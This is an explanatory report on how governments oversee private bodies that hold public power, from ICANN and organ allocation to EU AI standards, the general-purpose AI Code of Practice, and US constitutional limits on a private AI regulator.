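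ICANN's best-known intervention concerned .org, which many charities use. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, despite thousands of objections, and charities feared that the new owner would raise fees or censor websites. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, which the board refused on 30 April 2020.

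Two weeks before the vote, California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary. The board cited his letter in its decision. ICANN has had no overseeing government since 2016, but it still has to obey California law because it is incorporated there. Its supporters can cite the decision as evidence that an allocating body can protect the public without a government above it, but the attorney general's involvement weakens that evidence.

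### Which review powers does allocation need?

Losing applicants can challenge a ranking only if they can see how the body produced it. The lung network publishes its formulas. Before the 2023 score began, it also offered an online tool that let people change the weights and see how the order of patients shifted, as the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) shows. A regulator should require something similar of any body that uses a score. Publishing the criteria also makes it harder to adjust them quietly for a favoured applicant.

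But published criteria are not enough to tell whether anyone follows them. Regulators detected the rise in skipped patients because the network records each ranked list and who received the organ. The overseeing regulator needs direct access to those records, and independent researchers need a version without names. The regulator also needs the body's internal correspondence when something goes wrong. Jones Day's *Coalition of hospitals and patients obtain Eleventh Circuit decision unsealing documents* (2021) reports that UNOS fought to keep documents in the liver case sealed until an appeals court ordered their release in 2021. The law firm described the documents as evidence of bad faith.

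Individual appeals have to come early enough to help, because a patient cannot recover lungs that surgeons have already given to someone else. The network therefore lets a hospital ask a review board of specialists for extra points before an offer arrives, if the formula underrates a patient's condition. After the network refuses to recognise a transplant programme, the programme has 30 days to appeal to the Secretary under federal regulations (eCFR). For internet names, the body could suspend an award until an independent panel has ruled, because a delay there causes financial loss rather than deaths.

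If the formula itself is wrong, correcting it for one patient doesn't help the others. The regulator then needs the power to change the rule quickly and temporarily. Under section 121.4, a policy normally stays in force while the Secretary considers a critical comment, but the Secretary can suspend it if patients may be at risk. In Holman's case, the network redrew its boundaries in four days, and the one-year limit gave people who had missed the emergency vote a chance to object.

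None of these powers is very credible if nobody else can do the private body's work. For decades HHS could criticise UNOS but had no obvious replacement for it. ICANN's by-laws at least set out a procedure for moving its central technical functions to another operator. The regulator should own the data and software, or have a right to use them, so that a failing contractor cannot take them away.

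The government is now testing this idea on the 55 local organisations that recover organs. In August 2026 HHS moved to decertify one of them, Network for Hope, over patient safety failures. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, warned that the move could disrupt donation in Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia. A federal rule completed in November should open 35 territories to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). The rule also lets new organisations apply and gives some that take over a territory more time to stabilise it. The local organisations' trade association estimates that 42 per cent of the industry could fall into the lowest tier and lose certification, so it may be hard to find enough competent successors.

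### Can political review make allocation worse?

In June 2013 Kathleen Sebelius, then the health secretary, refused to exempt Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, from a rule that put children her age behind adults for adult lungs. Sarah's parents had gone to the press. Sebelius did not want an official to choose who lived, and giving lungs to Sarah would deny them to a patient whose family had not attracted publicity. A judge ordered the department to suspend the age rule for Sarah, and she had a transplant a week later. The transplant network then let other children apply for similar exceptions. People who distrust political review fear that it will favour patients with lawyers and publicity.

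Politicians can also put local interests first, as they did in the 1990s when some states tried to keep organs donated there, and officials can impose deadlines that leave no time to think. But the experts have their own interests. Transplant centres gain or lose patients when the boundaries move, and for years the network defended territories that it could not justify medically.

The recent change to the lung score is a harder case. In October 2025 HRSA reported that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had risen after the 2023 score came into use. The board responded on 20 November with an emergency vote to give distance more weight, hoping that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of each list would reduce the temptation to skip patients. It did not consult the public first, and the new weights were not used until May 2026.

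Public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* were hostile. Several commenters claimed that the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and that early modelling had predicted more deaths among high-risk patients. One doctor wrote that skipping had already declined under public scrutiny, so the network could have enforced the existing rules. Another, Neeraj Sinha, argued that a six-month wait showed there had been no emergency. Most of these people treat lung patients or have needed lungs, but their claims still need checking against the network's data. If enforcement was the problem, the board chose an odd remedy, because it moved patients like Ruth down the list for something recovery organisations had done.

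HRSA set a better model in the 2017 lung case. It identified a possible conflict with the law and demanded an answer within days, but left the remedy to lung experts. In the liver case, HHS had better grounds for rejecting the territories than for allowing so little time to replace them. The 2025 amendment does include one safeguard. It expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board consults the public and adopts it permanently.

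## How does the European Union control the private standards its laws rely on?

The European Union uses private standards to fill in the details of its laws on products from toys to lifts and, since 2024, on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can refuse to give a private standard legal effect but cannot edit it. FERC is in much the same position, but the Commission can also write its own rules if the private bodies fail. It has so far chosen not to do this for AI, although the standards bodies missed two deadlines and the EU postponed part of its AI law.

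### How a private standard gains legal effect

Since 1985 EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. For example, the AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 15 requires it to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure and does not explain how to measure accuracy.

To get those details, the Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, which bring together 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025). Member states vote on the request before it goes out, and the organisations may decline it. If they accept, a committee of experts appointed by the national bodies writes a draft. Anyone can comment on the draft through a national body, and the national bodies then vote on it.

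The European Commission uses a checklist to assess the finished standard. According to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, officials check, for instance, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

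Under Article 40 of the AI Act, firms that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. For some products, such as facial recognition systems, a company may assess its own product only if it follows the standards in full. Otherwise it has to hire a private certifier, as makers of many medical devices do.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard falls short of the law. Under Article 11 of the Standardisation Regulation of 2012, the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the EU's Official Journal. Withdrawal ends the presumption that products meeting the standard comply with the law, but does not by itself make existing products illegal. Germany, for example, objected that standards for sports floors and wood flooring did not deal properly with harmful vapours. In 2017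 the Commission kept the citations with a restriction. Germany sued for stronger action but lost its final appeal in 2020.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none likely to appear there within a reasonable period. A firm that does not follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

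### Meroni and the limits of delegation

European judges began to limit private rule-making long before the EU had a standards policy. In the 1950s the High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, let private bodies manage a scheme that taxed steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. An Italian steelmaker called Meroni challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and only if it could check their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion, because that would let a private body make the Authority's policy choices. It also could not exempt that body from duties that bound the Authority itself, such as giving reasons.

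The Court has not used *Meroni* to strike down the standards system, but the judgment means the Commission must be able to defend the system by showing that legislators set the requirements, that firms may depart from the standards, and that a public body decides which standards have legal effect. The Commission could not show the last of these if it cited whatever standards CEN and CENELEC sent it.

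### James Elliott and the duty to monitor

In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled directly that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting and monitoring the work. Ireland's Supreme Court had asked about the European standard for crushed stone, in a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building.

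This made it harder for the Commission to treat a citation as a formality. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had since revised its template for requests, written guidance for officials on checking standards, and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It also listed its standardisation handbook among the changes, but the edition it cites dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

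For AI, the Commission registered seven officials as observers in the drafting committee. They explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found, among other faults, requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act.

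Early review should save time because, according to the Commission, external consultants used to find serious defects only when a standard was finished. But Commission officials who have advised a committee for years may find it awkward to reject its standard.

### Public.Resource.Org and the right to read

Public.Resource.Org, the American non-profit that ASTM sued for posting its standards online, and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the two groups sued. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that affects them. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

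The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. But it argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It also says that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. If the Commission is right, the public has a right to see a standard only after the committee has settled it, although people can object earlier, during the consultation on the draft.

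The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, saw the law as less settled. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on papers from the drafting process. Her inquiry led her to ask the Commission on 27 November to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

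### Who writes the AI standards?

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. Anjinho's inquiry began with a complaint about the committee from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group wanted to know which companies the committee's experts worked for, and the Commission replied that it did not know. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

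The two sides also disagree about how many experts come from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire, launched that March, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both figures could be accurate, because a self-employed consultant might count as industry in one and independent in the other, and a voluntary questionnaire misses people who do not reply. The Commission has no official statistics that would resolve the disagreement.

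Headcounts are also a poor guide to influence. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work of every kind. On average, the consumer group, ANEC, gets €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation gets €366,000. In JTC 21, Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the unions lead a group that tries to widen participation. But the environmental group mostly just follows the AI work, according to the Commission.

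Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning experts with conflicts of interest, but CEN and CENELEC could keep them all on the committee and publish a list of their employers.

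### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the updated edition of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre had warned in 2024 that the committees were struggling to agree even on which new standards to write. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

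In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. According to the law firm CMS, the package cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A small group may well write faster, but the legitimacy of a private standard depends partly on how many people had a chance to challenge it.

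The Commission also missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk AI systems. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that an industry group, Chamber of Progress, used the missed deadlines to argue for delaying the law. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

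By then the EU's legislators had agreed to delay the rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for uses such as hiring, education and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* explains that firms would otherwise have had to meet requirements before the technical specifications were finished.

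The Commission originally proposed to start the rules once standards or other guidance were ready, or on the later dates if they were not. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which removed an incentive for companies on the committee to delay their own obligations by drafting slowly. Nobody has shown that companies stalled on purpose, but outsiders cannot check without the committee's minutes.

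The Commission did not write common specifications, although the missed deadline met one of Article 41's conditions for doing so. CEN and CENELEC kept promising standards by the end of 2026, so the Commission could not easily claim that none would appear within a reasonable period. It would also have needed many of the experts those bodies relied on. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Still, in DeMarzo and colleagues' model an industry body responds to a believable threat of takeover, and this statement weakened the Commission's threat.

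The first AI standard reached the Official Journal in October 2026, about 41 months after the first request. EN 18286:2026 covers quality management, and firms that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It addresses a firm's procedures, as did the Responsible Care audits, which had no measurable effect. The other standards were still in development that month. EU authorities can punish violations, but they will need the unfinished standards on matters such as accuracy to judge the systems themselves.

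The Commission is also reconsidering the Standardisation Regulation. Its June 2025 evaluation found that consumer, union and environmental groups still struggled with the length and cost of the standard-setting process. The Commission planned to propose a revision in 2026.

### Are engineers deciding questions of rights?

A standard for lifts is mainly about keeping people from falling, but standards for AI also have to address discrimination and privacy, where people disagree about the goal as well as the method. In a letter opening her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices".

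The software that ranks job applicants shows how such a choice can look like a technical detail. These numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants shortlisted | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

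The software passes if the standard requires qualified applicants in both groups to have the same chance of being shortlisted, but fails if it requires similar shortlisting rates for the groups as a whole. An engineer can calculate both results but cannot tell from them which test is fair, because that depends on why fewer people in group B count as qualified and whether employers should have to make up for it.

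Defenders of standards reply that someone has to choose a test. The Act asks for "appropriate" accuracy, and without a standard each company could pick the test on which its own product did best. The Commission adds that turning legal requirements into specifications requires highly technical expertise, and that private firms are the main users of those specifications. A common test would at least let critics compare products and publicly challenge the choice of test. The committee could also require companies to report both measures and leave the judgement to regulators and courts.

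This reply works well for standards on record-keeping or test methods, but it is weaker for standards that set which differences between groups are acceptable. The Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. If officials treat the choice between the two hiring tests as technical, no public official will have made it, which is hard to reconcile with *Meroni*. But they do not have to treat it as technical, and they can refuse to cite a standard that protects rights too weakly. Article 41 lists such weak protection as a ground for common specifications.

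### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU writes detailed rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in codes of practice, which are faster to produce than harmonised standards. The AI Act calls these general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which may pose "systemic risk". Harmonised standards could cover general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Until such standards exist, developers can use codes of practice under Article 56 to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

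The Commission's AI Office began work on a code in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others took part. Campaigners complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

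On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code an adequate way to show compliance with the Act's duties for these models in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission issued its judgment as an opinion and did not use its separate power under Article 56 to give the Code general validity throughout the EU, so developers remained free not to sign. If it had found the Code inadequate, it could have written common rules itself.

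OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

Signing the Code gives a developer less than following a harmonised standard would, because the Code creates no presumption of compliance. Parts of the Code also need interpretation, including a commitment that requires developers to decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks. Fifteen months after the Code appeared, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of that commitment and a checklist for carrying it out.

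The Ombudsman has also looked into possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on energy use (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). She closed that inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

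Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through its public interface or source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

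These powers apply to Meta as much as to the companies that signed the Code. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way, and may face more questions. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has not necessarily broken the law, since the Commission can fine it only for violating the Act or defying the Commission's demands. But the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so keeping them can reduce the fine.

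## How much public power may a private body hold under the US Constitution?

American judges, like the European judges in *Meroni*, limit how much public power a government can hand to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may help the federal government govern only if a public agency keeps the final decision. Judges base the doctrine partly on the Constitution's division of power among Congress, the president and the courts, and partly on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. The doctrine is fairly settled for bodies that propose rules, but judges still disagree about bodies that investigate and punish.

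### Two coal cases

Coal prices collapsed during the Great Depression, and mine owners cut wages to undersell one another. A 1935 act let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half its miners. The limits then bound every mine in the scheme. Similar agreements set minimum wages in each district. A mine that stayed out paid a 15 per cent tax on its coal, while one that joined paid 1.5 per cent.

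In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a shareholder sued to stop the company from joining a federal scheme that let some coal producers set the wages their rivals had to pay. A large producer might easily afford a wage that would close a smaller mine. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) quotes the Court, which called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business.

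Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. Although the producers still had plenty to gain from high prices, the Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission and worked under its supervision.

### Amtrak and the freight railways

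Amtrak, the American passenger railway, runs most of its trains on track owned by freight companies. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a public agency, to write punctuality standards together. A freight company that delayed Amtrak's trains could face an investigation and have to pay damages. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed about the standards, either could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would bind both.

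The freight companies objected that Amtrak was a private company helping to regulate them. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2013. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2015 because Amtrak was, for this purpose, part of the government. Congress and the president had created it, controlled its board and supervised its budget.

In 2016 the appeals court struck the law down again, this time for denying the freight companies due process. Amtrak competed with them for use of the track, so the law could not let Amtrak regulate them, even if Amtrak was a public body. Two years later the court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest of the law stand, because Amtrak could then no longer set standards without the agency's consent. Smaller AI developers could raise the same objection to a standards body run by their largest rivals, and a public charter would not resolve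 it.

### Why the FCC's approval was enough

The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is now the main precedent on how closely an agency must supervise a private body. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) subsidises telephone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay for this through the Universal Service Fund. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), runs the fund from day to day.

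Every quarter USAC estimates the fund's spending and adds up the revenue that the companies expect to earn. The first figure divided by the second is the "contribution factor", the share of its revenue that each company must pay. If USAC expects the fund to spend $2 billion and the companies expect to earn $8 billion, the factor is 25 per cent, and a company that expects to earn $10 million pays $2.5 million. If USAC overestimates the spending by $200 million, the factor rises to 27.5 per cent and the same company pays another $250,000. The FCC set the actual factor at 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022.

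Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit, argued that the FCC rubber-stamped USAC's figures and had therefore let a private company set the charge. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The FCC appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, and USAC has to follow the FCC's rules. The Court also held that a private body may make recommendations if they take effect only with the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

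The ruling depends on who has the legal authority to decide, and an agency that approves a figure without much thought has still decided. It is responsible for the result and can reject the next one. A stricter test would also be awkward to apply, because judges would have to determine how carefully officials had considered each estimate.

The Court did not have to decide whether an agency's silence alone amounts to consent, because FCC officials had already reviewed USAC's estimates. After that review, the FCC publishes the factor and has 14 days to make further changes before the factor counts as approved. Whether silence is enough also matters for FINRA rules that take effect when the SEC misses its deadline, although the SEC's power to rewrite them later probably makes them easier to defend under the Constitution.

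### The harder case of enforcement

A search, a suspension or an expulsion can cause harm before an agency learns of it, whereas a proposed rule harms nobody while it awaits the agency's approval.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, faced this problem in 2023. A FINRA panel had already ordered its expulsion for misusing customers' money and charging them improper fees, and had ordered it to stop those practices. While Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and began a faster proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, so Alpine would have had to close at once. Winning at the SEC months later might have come too late to revive the firm.

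In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting review had passed. Two of the three judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA could not hold the power to expel firms without prior SEC review. They let FINRA's own hearing go ahead, though the third judge would have stopped that too. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, not FINRA's fines or shorter suspensions. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

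The litigation over horse racing raises the same problem for every kind of penalty. Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020 after doping scandals and a series of deaths on racetracks. The law's defenders counted 441 thoroughbred deaths from racing injuries in 2019, according to *Supreme Court backs enforcement of law intended to clean up horse racing* (Fritze and Church, 2024). The Act put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Four of the Authority's nine governors come from the industry.

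The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and Louisiana, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and could not substitute its own policy. Later that year, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the authority's rules, in almost the same words as the SEC's power over FINRA. That largely settled the argument about rules, but the one about enforcement continued, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*.

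Two of them have since reached opposite results. If the authority suspends a trainer for doping, the suspension normally starts at once. The trainer can ask an FTC judge to consider the whole case afresh and can then appeal to the commissioners. The judge or the commissioners can pause the suspension in the meantime, but they do not have to.

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's review comes too late. The authority can open an investigation, issue a fine or go to court without asking the FTC, and the FTC has no express power to overrule the authority's decision to bring charges. A trainer under investigation may also settle to avoid a worse penalty, in which case the FTC never reviews the evidence. Hegarty (2026), in *Court of Appeals strikes a blow to HISA*, described the ruling as setting up a possible Supreme Court case.

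The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, had upheld the law in December 2025. It reasoned in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* that the FTC has the final say on both rules and penalties, and that if the FTC wanted more control, it could write a rule requiring the authority to ask permission before bringing a case. The challengers had also attacked the whole law instead of a particular penalty, so they had to show that no use of it could be valid.

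The government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid use of the authority's power. The authority limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. If it penalises a jockey after watching a video of the race, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. The example is a good answer to a challenge to the whole law, but it is also the government's easiest case. If the authority searches a trainer's stable, the FTC cannot undo the search by reviewing it afterwards.

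*Consumers' Research* gives some support to both courts. The FCC had to approve the contribution factor before anyone paid it, which supports the Fifth Circuit's demand for control in advance. But the Supreme Court also relied on the FCC's power to make rules for USAC and to review USAC's actions afresh. The FTC has similar powers over the horseracing authority, which supports the other court.

In August 2026 the government and the authority asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. Oklahoma and other challengers had already appealed the Sixth Circuit's. The petitions were still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the Eighth Circuit, the third court told to reconsider, had not ruled again by June. The law stayed in force in most of the country, but an injunction protected Louisiana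 racing from it.

A NERC penalty takes effect only after a 31-day wait, so FERC can intervene before the company pays. This partly avoids the problem that divided these courts.

Having a public agency impose the final penalty may not settle the constitutional question either. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. A New Jersey farm used that ruling to challenge more than $212,000 in penalties over its foreign workers' poor conditions (Fritze, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*, 2026). The justices heard the case on 10 November 2026 and seemed divided (Totenberg and Hopz, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*, 2026). If the farm wins, Congress may have to send more penalties through the courts,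 including some that a private body now proposes and an agency confirms.

### When is a private body part of the government?

The private nondelegation doctrine applies only to private bodies, and a statute's label does not settle whether a body is private. In a 1995 case, also about Amtrak, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress had created the corporation, whether it served government goals, and whether the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Courts now also consider other forms of government control.

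| Body | How it began | Who chooses its board | How courts have treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | Congress created it | Mostly the president, with the Senate's consent | Government |
| PCAOB | Congress created it | The SEC | Government |
| USAC | Industry set it up on the FCC's orders | The FCC | Private |
| Horseracing authority | Private founders set it up, and Congress gave it a role | Its own nominating committee and board | Private |
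| FINRA | Brokers' associations merged | Member firms and the board | Generally private |

A body that counts as part of the government can investigate and punish without breaching the private nondelegation doctrine, but it must follow other rules, including the Constitution's Appointments Clause. That clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint anyone who holds a continuing post with significant federal authority, so member firms could not elect such a person.

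The president must also have enough control over these officials once they are in office. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a small audit firm that the board had criticised challenged the rules on dismissing board members. The statute calls the PCAOB a private corporation, but both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could dismiss a board member only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for good cause. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection together left the president with too little control. It let the SEC dismiss board members at will and left the board's powers intact.

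In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that protected regulatory agencies from presidential control, as Totenberg reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026). Presidents therefore have more influence over the agencies that supervise private bodies. Supporters of presidential control say voters can hold the president responsible for what agencies do. But a developer that has lost an argument over a safety rule may now find lobbying the White House more useful than persuading the regulator's engineers.

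The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the clause should apply to anyone who exercises significant federal power, even at a private body. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the horseracing litigation. If the Supreme Court accepted it, the horseracing authority's governors would hold office unlawfully because no public official appointed them, and FINRA's governors could face the same challenge.

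### Could a FINRA for AI survive?

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law asks how much public power a private body may hold in his 2026 paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Frazier starts with the reasons for delegating. The government knows less about AI than developers do, and its procedures are too slow for the pace of change or may become arbitrary. Existing public institutions are poorly suited to making the large investments that the science of testing needs. Other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the US government.

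Frazier takes this argument seriously but considers it incomplete. Audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways, and he thinks its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

Some of his reasons for delegating fit the case law better than others. Expertise is a reason to let a private body write the first draft, but the coal producers of 1936 had expertise too, and the Supreme Court still struck down their scheme. Speed is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Congress could give an agency a deadline of a few days. Foreign trust is harder to reconcile with the case law, because an evaluator that is more independent of the American government may be easier for other countries to accept, but is harder to defend constitutionally if it also has power over American firms.

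Suppose a consortium of AI developers writes a test of whether a model can break into a power company's computers. If the consortium only publishes the results, it exercises no government power, so the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply. An agency could use the scores to decide which developers to inspect first. If Congress banned any model that failed the test, the statute should cite a fixed edition, so that the consortium could not change the law by revising the test.

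Congress could instead make the test mandatory after an agency has approved it. *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* both support this design. The agency should be able to reject a test on policy grounds, because the Fifth Circuit objected in 2022 that the FTC lacked that power over racing rules. The arrangement would be legally safer still if the agency could also rewrite the test, which FERC cannot do with grid standards.

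The consortium's power would be hardest to defend if it could block a model's release by itself. Its members would be deciding when a rival could sell its product, which is close to what the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*. In 1928 the Court had also struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours veto a home for the elderly poor. As in *Alpine*, a later reversal might not repair the damage, because a developer whose model waited three months could lose customers for good. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning might save such a law from a challenge to the whole of it, if the agency could control the consortium's procedures and review each refusal afresh. But that reasoning would help the agency little if a developer sued over the blocking of its own model.

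Congress could get most of the same protection by banning the release of the most capable models until an agency approves it. The consortium would test each model and recommend a decision. An act of Congress, rather than a rival's vote, would still keep a dangerous model off the market during the review. For models already in use, the consortium could warn the agency, which would decide whether to suspend them. INPO and the NRC divide their work in a similar way.

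If Congress wanted the body itself to investigate and punish, the PCAOB would be a safer model than FINRA. The government would have to appoint the board, so the developers could advise it but not run it.

### Lawful approval and careful approval

After *Consumers' Research*, an agency with two engineers would probably satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine even if it approved every test from the consortium within a day of receiving it. Such a review would do little to protect the public. The doctrine does not require the agency to have its own laboratory, see the developers' internal results or know when a test is too easy.

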